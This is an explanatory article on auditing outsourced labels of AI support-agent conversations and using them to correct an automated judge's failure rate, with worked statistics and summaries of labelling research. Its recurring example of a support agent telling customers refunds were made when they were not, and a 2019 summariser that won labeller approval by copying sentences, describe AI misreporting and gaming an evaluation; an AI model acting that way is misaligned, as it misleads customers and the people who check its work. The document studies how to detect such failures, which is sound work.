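The audit's estimate of missed failures is its least precise, because at a base rate of 10%, 100 random transcripts contain only about ten failures. The outside reviewers caught six of them, so their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Finding 100 failures by random sampling would require auditing about 1,000 transcripts, at a cost of $20,000.

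It is cheaper to take more of the sample from places where failures are likely. Missed failures are all among the transcripts that the outside reviewers passed, so the company needs a warning sign other than the reviewers' overall verdict. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) suggest negative feedback, support tickets, escalations, and extremes such as unusually long responses or many tool calls. A flag from the automated judge or a fail vote from one of the three reviewers would also work.

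Suppose the reviewers failed 56 of the 400 transcripts and passed 344, of which 64 have a warning sign. Staff still read 100, but now they choose them at random within each group:

| Group | Transcripts | Audited | Failures found | Each stands for | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers failed it | 56 | 28 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Passed, with a warning sign | 64 | 32 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
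| Passed, no warning sign | 280 | 40 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 19 | | 43 |

The reviewers caught an estimated 24 of 43 failures, or 56%. For the same money, staff found 19 failures instead of about ten, and the standard error of the catch rate in this batch fell from roughly 13 percentage points to 10. The estimate must be weighted because staff read half the transcripts in the first two groups but only a seventh of those in the third. Without the weights, the catch rate would be 12 of 19, or 63%.

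The single failure in the third group stands for seven, so the estimate depends heavily on it. If staff had found none there, the catch rate would be 67%, and if they had found two, it would be 48%. This group is worth checking even though it yields few failures. The kettle conversation could easily be in it if the judge and all three reviewers passed it while the customer was still waiting for the money.

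Staff shouldn't know which group a transcript comes from, since seeing a warning sign might sway them as much as seeing a label. Shuffling the 100 transcripts and hiding the warning signs prevents this.

### Sorting the disagreements

Next, someone senior settles the 12 disagreements from the random audit. This person sees both labels and the reasons for them, but not who gave which, and checks the payment log if there is one. Besides the correct label, the company needs to know why the two sides differed.

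| Cause | Example | Number | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A reviewer didn't read the tool results | 4 | Correct the label, tell the person, recheck similar transcripts |
| Gap in the rubric | No rule on sending customers to a web form | 5 | Write the rule and relabel the transcripts it affects |
| Difference of standard | One side finds a brisk reply rude | 3 | Decide whose standard applies, then teach it with examples |

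Outside reviewers made three of the four mistakes, each time passing a conversation in which a refund had failed. A staff member made the fourth by overlooking a wrong delivery date. Three missed refund failures in the 100 audited transcripts suggest about nine more in the 300 that nobody audited, so correcting only the audited labels isn't enough. The company could search the unaudited transcripts for payment errors and have someone reread the matches.

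A mistake that an annotator keeps repeating is usually a misunderstanding. *Auto-Features* (2026) had annotators match phrases in car adverts to a list of features, then compared the labels from each of 44 annotator accounts with a language model's. Two accounts had kappas of only 0.03 and 0.23, while people typically reached 0.64 with each other. The researchers read all 30 records from these two accounts and found that both habitually linked unrelated things. In one advert, for example, "Alarm" was matched to a power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel. The scores helped the researchers choose which work to check, but they had to read it to find out what had gone wrong. Their original rule for flagging accounts would have missed both, because it also required poor agreement with other annotators, and too few people had labelled the same items to measure that.

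Replacing the reviewers won't fix a gap in the rubric. In an example from Chrome for Developers, one designer takes "playful" to mean creative language and another takes it to mean bright colours. In *Mind the Goal* (2025), expert reviewers and language models applied the same written instructions to chatbot conversations. They disagreed on at least one of three questions in about a quarter of the conversations, and disagreed most about the root cause of a failure. The paper attributes the disagreement to ambiguous definitions and predicts, but does not show, that it will fall below 5%.

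Gaps are easier to find if reviewers mark the message or tool result that decided their label. For *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators labelled sentences that expressed an evaluation. The guidelines didn't make clear whether implied evaluations counted as well as explicit ones. The researchers also struggled to check the labels because they didn't know which part of a sentence an annotator had focused on.

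If both sides have read the same evidence and understood the rule but still disagree, they are applying different standards. The company normally decides which standard applies, but it should first consider whether its staff, who read the agent's replies every day, may have got used to a tone that customers dislike. It should also look at the individual votes, which a majority label hides. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates this with ratings of toxic text. If the outside reviewers voted three to nil against staff, they probably share a different standard or a misreading, whereas a vote of two to one could easily have gone the other way. Any difference that the company can't remove will carry over into an automated score that it corrects with these labels.

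### How well do staff agree with each other?

If outside reviewers agree with staff on 88% of transcripts, that is close to the best possible result when two members of staff agree with each other on 89%, but disappointing when they agree on 98%. A company that doesn't measure agreement among its own staff may hold the supplier to a standard that nobody meets.

Experts' agreement varies widely with the question. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts independently labelled how AI models responded when users disagreed with them. They matched on 77.5% of labels. Their kappa was 0.91 on whether the model had explicitly apologised but only 0.54 on what happened to its original claim. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of labels for 25 records of AI agents doing research.

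Agreement between experts also depends on which items they read. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) split texts by whether several language models had labelled them alike. Experts agreed with each other on 93% of the texts where the models agreed and on 60% of those where they didn't. A company that measured agreement among its staff on easy transcripts, and agreement between staff and outside reviewers on hard ones, would blame the supplier for the difficulty of the sample. The company therefore needs to compare staff with each other on the same transcripts it uses to check the reviewers.

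If a second member of staff labels the same 100 transcripts, for another $2,000, the company can calculate:

Extra disagreement = average disagreement between outside reviewers and each member of staff − disagreement between the two members of staff

Suppose the outside label differs from one staff member's on 12% of transcripts and from the other's on 14%, while the two staff members differ from each other on 9%. The outside label's average disagreement with staff is 13%, so the extra disagreement is four percentage points. *Observational Equivalence* made a similar comparison in three studies, using disagreement among its trained coders as the baseline. As far as the data could show, the coders differed from the original experts no more than from each other. In the support example, the outside label is a majority of three, so it contains less random error than one person's label. The extra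 disagreement could therefore be zero even if the outside reviewers applied a slightly different standard.

Staff mistakes distort the count of missed failures most of all. Suppose 10 of the 100 transcripts are true failures and a staff member mislabels a random 5% of both failures and passes. On average, that person will fail 14 transcripts: 9.5 true failures and 4.5 that should have passed. A perfect outside reviewer would then appear to have missed 4.5 of 14 failures, or 32%. The company should therefore settle the disagreements before it calculates how many failures the supplier missed or complains about them.

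### Four papers from the AI laboratories

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their work with outside labellers. The labellers mostly compared pieces of AI-written text, and the laboratories trained models on their choices. The labellers gave preferences rather than passes or fails, but the researchers faced the same problem of getting strangers to apply the laboratory's standard.

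For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI bought labels from Scale AI, a labelling company. In one task, labellers chose the most cheerful of four continuations of a story, and in another, the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers gave Scale written instructions and about 100 examples they had labelled themselves. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labellers and tested everyone else on items where those labellers agreed. Most of the test items therefore reflected Scale's interpretation of the task.

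The researchers checked the match afterwards by having two of them label a sample of 100 queries. On summaries, a researcher and a labeller chose the same option 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% for guessing. Two labellers matched each other 46% of the time, more often than they matched the researchers, which is what a shared difference of standard would look like. On cheerful continuations, labellers matched the researchers slightly more often (44%) than each other (38%), which looks more like ordinary noise. The margins of error are up to five points, so neither pattern is certain. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and labellers, but according to its own table those are the figures for labellers with each other.)

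The trained model's summaries made it clear that labellers and researchers were applying different standards. The model had learned to summarise mainly by copying whole sentences, and labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts. The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. They describe "a mismatch between the notion of quality we wanted" and what labellers evaluated. Labellers filled this gap in the rubric with their own standard, apparently from the start. The researchers report drift only in an earlier version, where labellers gave scores from 1 to 10 and those scores shifted as the model changed.

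Labels also went into training almost as soon as they arrived, and the researchers often found a drop in quality only after a run had finished. Auditing each batch before using it avoids this.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix the mismatch between labellers' and researchers' judgement. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few labellers, and then wrote the instructions. New labellers went through paid training, where they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They then answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

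Labellers chose between two summaries, so guessing would produce 50% agreement. They agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The table also shows each figure as a share of the possible improvement over guessing, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, so that readers can compare the two papers.

| Task | Guessing | Labellers with researchers | Researchers with each other |
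|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuations, 2019 | 25% | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 25% | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 50% | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |

On this scale, researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both years, so the task probably hadn't become much easier. But labellers went from far below that level to at least matching it. This is good evidence that outsiders can learn a buyer's standard, though the researchers changed too much at once to tell which change mattered most. The 77% comes from comparisons of summaries by one model. Across the labels used for training, Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% agreement, ranging from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best on the easiest.

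Using the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons, so a staff benchmark should come from labels given before any discussion. The researchers put one familiar kind of comparison into most batches to check whether labellers' preferences shifted over the months, and they stayed fairly constant.

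*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants had to match the researchers' judgement on sensitive text and on rankings of answers, with a flexible cut-off of 75% for each. The contractors who passed later agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group from the same suppliers whom OpenAI had not screened. Both figures measure agreement among contractors, whereas the screening selected for agreement with the researchers, so the lower figure does not show that screening did harm.

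OpenAI's own standard changed during the project as well. Researchers amended confusing instructions, and they asked labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Labellers could correctly prefer an answer under one set of instructions and reject it under the other, so an audit that applied the later instructions to the earlier labels would have counted some correct labels as mistakes. The researchers also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", since labellers had to speculate about how someone might use it, and asked narrower questions instead.

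Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), mostly letting crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers selected workers by how well they wrote, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges, and didn't filter anyone for agreement. In a later comparison of about 320 examples, workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. That is 0.26 on the table's scale, close to the 2019 results. Workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have caught with a quick check.

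The models that Anthropic trained on these labels still improved considerably. A model can learn from labels with a lot of random error because it trains on tens of thousands of comparisons. The largest model trained to predict the workers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Labelling errors matter much more when a company estimates a failure rate from 400 transcripts.

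Comparable figures from 2025 and 2026 are harder to find. The closest are in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), which studies which information an AI agent may properly act on. Three outside annotators with PhD-level training each gave 2,400 labels, choosing from four options, without seeing the original labels or one another's. Their adjudicated consensus matched 78.9% of the authors' labels. The study treats this figure as descriptive, not as a measure of accuracy, and keeps the authors' labels for its main results. That is reasonable if the authors define the categories. But the annotators were well qualified and had a written guide, and their consensus still differed from the authors' labels about a fifth of the time. This suggests that expertise doesn't replace the kind of supervision that Stiennon and colleagues provided.

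### The case against outsourcing

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught more than 700 engineers and product managers to evaluate AI products, call outsourcing error analysis "usually a big mistake" in hamel.dev's *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?* Error analysis means reading transcripts to discover what goes wrong and why. If outsiders do it, the people who could fix the agent never see it fail. Outsiders also tend to label superficially, because they lack knowledge that experts have but can't fully write down, and getting them to agree takes even longer than with an internal team.

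The alternative is a "benevolent dictator", a single internal expert who has the final word on quality. For a support agent, hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) suggests the director of customer service. One person can't label everything, but Husain and Shankar think reading 100 varied transcripts thoroughly is worth more than reading thousands superficially. They call their advice "sharp opinions" rather than universal truths, and they sell a course on doing the work in-house.

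The laboratories' experience supports much of this. The labellers who rewarded copied sentences in 2019 were labelling superficially, by a standard the researchers hadn't thought to rule out. Stiennon and colleagues overcame the problem, but it took a great deal of the researchers' own time, as Husain and Shankar predict. A company that wants 400 transcripts labelled in a week, without further involvement, should expect results closer to those of 2019.

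The argument is weaker when the company already knows what it is looking for. Staff should do the error analysis that discovers, for example, that the agent reports refunds it hasn't made. But an outsider with a clear rule and access to the tool results can count how often this happens. hamel.dev makes an exception for mechanical, unambiguous tasks like this, once an internal process has defined the rubric, and another for work that needs no product knowledge, such as translation.

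Its remaining exception is for outside specialists who act as the company's own experts. AnkiHub, for instance, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its system's medical answers. Nearly any supplier of professionals could claim to fit this description, so a buyer should ask whether the labels require general professional knowledge or knowledge of the company's own rules. Medical students already know medicine when they're hired, but a retired customer-service manager may know a lot about refunds and nothing about this company's rule on opened kettles.

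One risk of the single-expert rule is that the expert may be inconsistent. According to hamel.dev, using a single expert has the advantage of eliminating conflicts between annotators, but the company could also use those conflicts to see when a question was unclear. Researchers who knew exactly what they wanted still chose the same one of two summaries only 73% of the time, and an expert working alone may be just as unsure about close cases without anyone noticing.

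A company can keep its single expert and test how consistent that expert's labels are. Some weeks after the audit, it can slip 40 of the same transcripts, without their old labels, into the expert's next batch. If the expert labels four of them differently, 10% of the labels are unstable, and some of the supplier's apparent errors will be the expert's. The expert can still make the final decision, because someone has to, and the company can use the close cases to find where the rubric needs another rule.

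### Criteria drift

Experts may also change their labels because reading transcripts has changed their minds. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine people who built software with language models as they used a tool for checking a model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people, places or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants marked its answers with a thumbs up or down and chose the criteria that automatic checks should apply.

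Some participants added a criterion when they came across a new kind of bad answer, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two people at first failed any answer that listed an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant began to wonder whether the model should be allowed to list "Nike" when the tweet had mentioned only "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

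Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22, in which people need criteria to grade answers but need to grade answers to work out their criteria. One participant twice marked an answer as bad, despite not thinking it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. A reviewer whose marks are perfectly consistent may therefore be applying a rule they no longer believe in.

The study suggests that the criteria might not settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. It compares the participants to courts, which keep refining the law as new cases come in. The suggestion is plausible but unproven, since participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, most were seeing the task for the first time, and the study didn't follow anyone into daily use. Criteria for a stable support agent might well settle after a few hundred transcripts and stay settled until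 the company changes the agent and it begins to fail in new ways.

Criteria drift is another reason for staff to read transcripts before they hire anybody, since they can't write a complete rubric without reading some. One participant wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 examples first. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. For *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, two of the researchers revised their instructions until they agreed on every label for ten items. That is a sensible start, but two people who normally agree 85% of the time would agree on all ten about one time in five.

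Drift can also make a good supplier look bad. Suppose that halfway through the audit, staff decide that "your refund is being processed" is acceptable while the bank is still confirming the payment. The outside reviewers marked such conversations as failures, as their rubric told them to, and now appear to have raised false alarms. Staff should finish the audit under the old rule, note the change and apply it from the next batch. Recording the rubric version with each label makes it easy to check later which rule applied.

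Changing a labelling rule will change the failure rate. If the rate falls from 10% to 8% in the month of the change, the agent may not have improved at all. To check, the company can have the same reviewers label about 50 of the affected transcripts under both versions of the rule. It can then restate last month's figure under the new rule and see how much of the drop came from changes in the agent.

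## How do human labels calibrate an automated metric?

Once a company trusts its human labels, it can use them to correct its automated judge's score and to improve the judge itself, but each use needs a separate set of labels.

### Improving the judge and measuring it

People improve a judge by reading the conversations where it disagreed with human labels and editing its prompt. After a few rounds, the prompt will usually fit those conversations better than it fits new ones. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a prompt on the same 100 transcripts, and that each version would agree with human labels on 93% of all conversations, with mistakes unrelated to those of the other versions. The best of the ten will typically score about 97% on the test, although it is no better than the other nine.

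Editing the judge's prompt to fit the same labels used for the correction can also make the corrected failure rate wrong. In the extreme case, the company edits the prompt until the judge agrees with people on all 400 transcripts, but the judge still flags 12% of the other conversations when only 10% are failures. The judge makes no errors on the 400 transcripts, so the correction changes nothing and the company reports 12%.

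It is easy to make the mistake of testing a revised judge on the same conversations used to revise it. Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring language models, has a guide to calibrating a judge that decides whether a support customer was passed to a human. In its example, the judge labels 35 conversations and catches 13 of the 14 that count as escalated. The guide recommends using the judge, and suggests editing the prompt to deal with the missed conversation and running it again on the same dataset. A perfect score on the second run would show only that the edit had fixed one known error. The first result is also weak evidence, because with 14 escalated conversations the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 99%.

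Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained language-model judges to rate an online shop's chatbot the way human annotators had. They left the models unchanged and learned 32 strings of numbers to place in front of the written prompt. They trained the judges on 9,615 chatbot replies, each rated by three people, and tested them on another 1,941. The trained judges agreed with people better than the untrained ones did in all 12 combinations of model and question. However, for the main results the researchers trained two variants of each judge and reported whichever did better on the test replies. With only two variants and a large test set, this probably inflated the reported agreement only a little.

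The same study includes a cheaper improvement that requires no training. When one of the models, Qwen 3.5 9B, rated toxicity from a short rubric, its alpha with the human ratings was −0.40, worse than chance. When it received the full guideline that the annotators had used, alpha rose to 0.76. The longer guideline had mixed effects on the other two questions, so a company should test it. With 400 labels a month, it can do so long before it has 9,615 labels.

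A company that labels transcripts every month can tune the judge on last month's and measure it on this month's, which keeps tuning and measurement separate at no extra cost. If it has only one batch of 400 labels, it could use 100 for tuning and 300 for measuring, which would make the margin of error about 15% wider than measuring on all 400. If someone edits the judge's prompt in response to the measuring labels, the company needs new labels to measure the judge again.

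### Correcting the 12%

Suppose the prompt is now fixed and, for the moment, that the human labels are all correct. The 400 random transcripts come out like this:

| | People fail | People pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Judge passes | 10 | 342 | 352 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The judge caught 30 of 40 failures, so its sensitivity is 0.75. It passed 342 of 360 good conversations, so its specificity is 0.95. The conversations it flags are a mixture of failures it catches and good conversations it gets wrong:

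Share flagged = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

The company knows everything here except the failure rate, so it can rearrange the equation:

Failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the judge's 12%, this gives (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.70 = 10%. Of the 12,000 conversations the judge flagged, about 7,500 were failures and 4,500 were false alarms. The judge missed another 2,500 failures.

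Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to automated judges and added a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's score and its error rates.

That uncertainty can be large when failures are rare. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, because a false-alarm rate of 3% could account for more than half of the positive results. But that rate came from another study with only 32 HIV-negative people, one of whom had tested positive. The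 corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

The formula can also produce a negative failure rate, which is impossible. If the judge flagged only 4% of conversations, the estimated failure rate would be −1.4%, because a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate should flag about 5% even when nothing has gone wrong. A small negative result may be due to chance, but a clearly negative one means that the error rates don't apply to these conversations.

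If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero and the formula has no answer. Such a judge flags good and bad conversations equally often, so its score contains no information about the failure rate. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 0.70 for the support company's judge. The smaller it is, the more the formula magnifies any error in its inputs.

### Prediction-powered inference

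In the support example, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. It uses the 400 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the direct evidence that 40 of the 400 random transcripts failed. Its 95% margin of error is 3.5 points either side, compared with 2.9 points if the company leaves out the judge's verdicts and divides 40 by 400.

Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected score to improve on the human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark to judge, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

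Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that makes fuller use of the labels. It takes the judge's score on the unlabelled conversations and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

Failure rate = judge's rate on the unlabelled conversations − (judge's rate on the labelled ones − people's rate on the labelled ones)

In the example, that is 12% − (12% − 10%), or 10% again. The method requires no assumptions about how the judge works or what mistakes it makes, but the labelled transcripts must be a random sample of the conversations the company wants to measure.

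The margin of error falls to 2.6 points because the method corrects for luck in the sample. Suppose the judge had flagged 13% of all conversations but still only 12% of the 400. The sample would then probably contain slightly too few failures, and the method would raise the estimate to 11%.

Raising it by a full point is too much, though, because some of those extra flags will be false alarms. Of the 48 transcripts that the judge flagged, people failed 62.5%. Of the 352 it passed, they failed 2.8%. A flag therefore raises the chance of failure by about 60 percentage points, and each extra flag should count as about 0.6 of a failure. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight of this kind:

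Failure rate = people's rate on the labelled conversations + weight × (judge's rate on the unlabelled ones − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

A weight of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.6, which cuts the margin to 2.2 points. The table compares the methods, and its middle column is for a judge that flags 13% of all conversations.

| Method | Judge flags 12% overall | Judge flags 13% overall | 95% margin |
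|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10% | 10% | ±2.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% | 11.4% | ±3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 10% | 11% | ±2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 10% | 10.6% | ±2.2 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the plain method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that no standard method can improve on the best-weighted version for pass-or-fail labels. An easy calculation gives nearly the same result. The company multiplies the 12,000 flagged conversations by 62.5% and the 88,000 passed ones by 2.8%, which gives 7,500 and about 2,500 failures, or about 10,000 in total.

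The weight matters more when the judge is poor. If the judge had missed 20 failures and raised 20 false alarms, the plain method's margin would be 3.1 points, wider than the margin from the human labels alone. With the best weight, adding the judge essentially never widens the margin.

A company can estimate its failure rate almost as precisely without having the judge label every conversation. If the judge labelled a random 10,000 as well as the 400, the margin would be 2.3 points instead of 2.2, and the bill would be about $330 instead of $3,150. The company might still want a verdict on every conversation so that it can find customers who need help.

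### How much labelling can a judge save?

The judge's contribution can be expressed as a number of labels. In the example, 400 human labels combined with the judge are as precise as about 690 human labels alone. With an unlimited supply of judged conversations, the multiplier depends only on the correlation between the judge's labels and people's:

Multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − correlation²)

The squared correlation here is about 0.42, so the multiplier is 1.7. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can get a higher multiplier from a random sample of pass-or-fail labels and a judge's verdicts.

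They also proved that the multiplier can't exceed two if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds. This limit applies, for example, when both rates are 90%. However many conversations the judge labelled, the company would still need at least half as many human labels as it would without the judge.

The support company's judge doesn't quite meet the condition, because it agrees with people on 93% of transcripts and the agent succeeds on only 90%. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit of two divided by the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the agent's. The judge makes 28 mistakes and the agent makes 40, so the limit is 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9. The actual figure of 1.7 is well below that.

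The agreement rate alone doesn't show how close a judge comes to the upper limit. The table lists several hypothetical judges labelling the same 400 transcripts.

| Failures caught (of 40) | False alarms (of 360) | Agreement with people | 400 labels are worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 93% | 690 |
| 40 | 40 | 90% | 720 |
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 400 |
| 20 | 0 | 95% | 760 |
| 38 | 6 | 98% | 2,000 |

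A judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time but saves no labels. A judge that catches every failure but raises 40 false alarms has the same agreement rate, yet nearly doubles the value of the labels. The last row shows that large savings are possible, but only with a judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the agent.

Dorner and colleagues tested judges on multiple-choice exam questions and on chatbot answers. The multiplier stayed below two except when the strongest models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give a probability instead of a plain yes or no raised the multiplier, but not past two for the best models. Today's judges are far better, but so are the agents, and the multiplier depends on how the two compare. A company that runs a cheap model as its support agent and an expensive one as its judge could reasonably hope for more than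 two.

A judge could also do better if checking the work is much easier than doing it. Handling an angry customer's refund may take several decisions, but comparing the agent's claim with the payment system's reply takes one. A judge that sees the tool results may therefore be much more reliable than the agent on this kind of failure.

### How many labels, and on which transcripts?

To halve a margin of error, a company needs roughly four times as many labels. At $15 per transcript for three outside reviewers, with no set-up or audit, the costs in the example are:

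| Transcripts labelled | Margin from labels alone | Margin with the weighted judge | Outside reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±4.5 points | $1,500 |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | ±2.2 points | $6,000 |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±1.4 points | $15,000 |
| 2,000 | ±1.3 points | ±1.0 point | $30,000 |

The right number of labels depends on the decision. 400 labels are plenty to tell whether the failure rate is nearer 10% or 20%, but 400 a month are too few to tell whether a new prompt has reduced failures from 10% to 8%, because the margin of error on the difference between two months is more than three percentage points.

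The company could also use the same 1,200 readings differently. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of failures and passes 95% of good conversations, their mistakes are unrelated, and the true failure rate is 10%.

| Transcripts | Reviewers per transcript | Failure rate the majority would report | Margin from labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 13.5% | ±1.9 points |
| 400 | 3 | 10.4% | ±3.0 points |
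| 240 | 5 | 10.0% | ±3.8 points |

Using one reviewer per transcript gives the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate itself is wrong. Using five removes almost all of that error but leaves too few transcripts for a precise estimate. Three is the best choice here, although more accurate reviewers would strengthen the case for having more transcripts read once each.

Research on the same trade-off often favours many more reviewers per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, looked for the fewest labels that would make a comparison of AI models reproducible after accounting for human disagreement. For every dataset they tested, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one metric, but this almost always required more than ten people per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget,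 collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer per item.

Pandita and colleagues found that the best balance between more reviewers and more items depends on the metric, and that extra reviewers help most with metrics that use the whole spread of responses. Such metrics suit questions of tone. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) also deals with questions where the criteria allow several reasonable ratings and a single correct label for each item can mislead. Whether a refund went through has one answer, so after the first few reviewers it is usually better to spend the money on more transcripts than on having ten people check each refund.

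A company can also get a more precise estimate from 400 labels by labelling more of the transcripts the judge flagged. These are the most uncertain group, since people fail 62.5% of them. Random sampling would include about 48 flagged transcripts, but the best split in the example is about 114 flagged and 286 passed, drawn at random within each group. If the company then weights each group by its share of all conversations, the margin falls from 2.2 points to 2.0. Matching that precision without a judge would take about 860 randomly chosen labels, just over twice as many. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved assumes uniform random sampling, and they name non-uniform sampling like this as a way to do somewhat better.

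Going further, to an even split of 200 and 200, would bring the margin back to 2.2 points, because the 88,000 conversations that the judge passed need most of the labels even though few of them are failures.

Lee and colleagues suggest a different way to divide the labels for the Rogan–Gladen formula. A company first labels a small pilot, with about ten true failures and ten true passes, and uses the judge's error rates on it to decide how many of each to collect. In the support example, this gives roughly 93 failures and 307 passes, which would only reduce the margin from 3.5 points to 3.4. The company can't tell which transcripts are true failures until someone has labelled them, so the method works best if the company already has a stock of labelled transcripts.

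*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) gives two reasons to be cautious about sending people the transcripts on which the judge is least confident. First, a judge's confidence may be low because it lacks information about what people would decide, or because it correctly predicts that they will disagree, and more labels help only in the first case. Second, the confidence that a judge reports may be worthless. When GPT-5.6 Terra had to predict the rolls of weighted dice with no information about the weighting, it reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100. When it was told only that the dice were weighted, the average was 0.4, though its predictions were about equally bad.

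Lail then tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Choosing the items where the judge seemed to lack the most knowledge removed 83% more error than choosing those with the most total uncertainty, but choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well. Lail explains that the judge's lack of knowledge was about the same for all these items, so the test couldn't show whether the more elaborate method would help elsewhere. For now, a company has little reason to use anything more complicated than the judge's pass or fail.

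Calibration should also test whether the automated judge is equally accurate on different kinds of conversation. A judge might catch nearly all wrong delivery dates but miss most false reports of refunds. A single correction for all conversations would still give the right total number of failures, but the wrong number for refunds. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that allows the judge's error rates to vary between groups. Getting enough labels for each group is difficult. If a tenth of conversations are about refunds, a random sample of 400 will contain about 40 of them, of which perhaps a handful will be failures.

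### When to label again

Suppose the judge flags 19% of conversations the following month. The company has no new labels, so it applies last month's corrections to the new figure. Rogan–Gladen gives 20%, plain prediction-powered inference gives 17%, and the weighted version gives 14%.

If the judge still catches 75% of failures and passes 95% of good conversations, the true failure rate is 20%. Those two rates don't depend on how many conversations fail, but the judge's average error does. Last month it overstated the failure rate by two points, and this month it understates it by one because there are more failures to miss. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased when the base rate differed between the labelled and unlabelled data. It is therefore the better choice for months without new labels, despite its wider margin of error.

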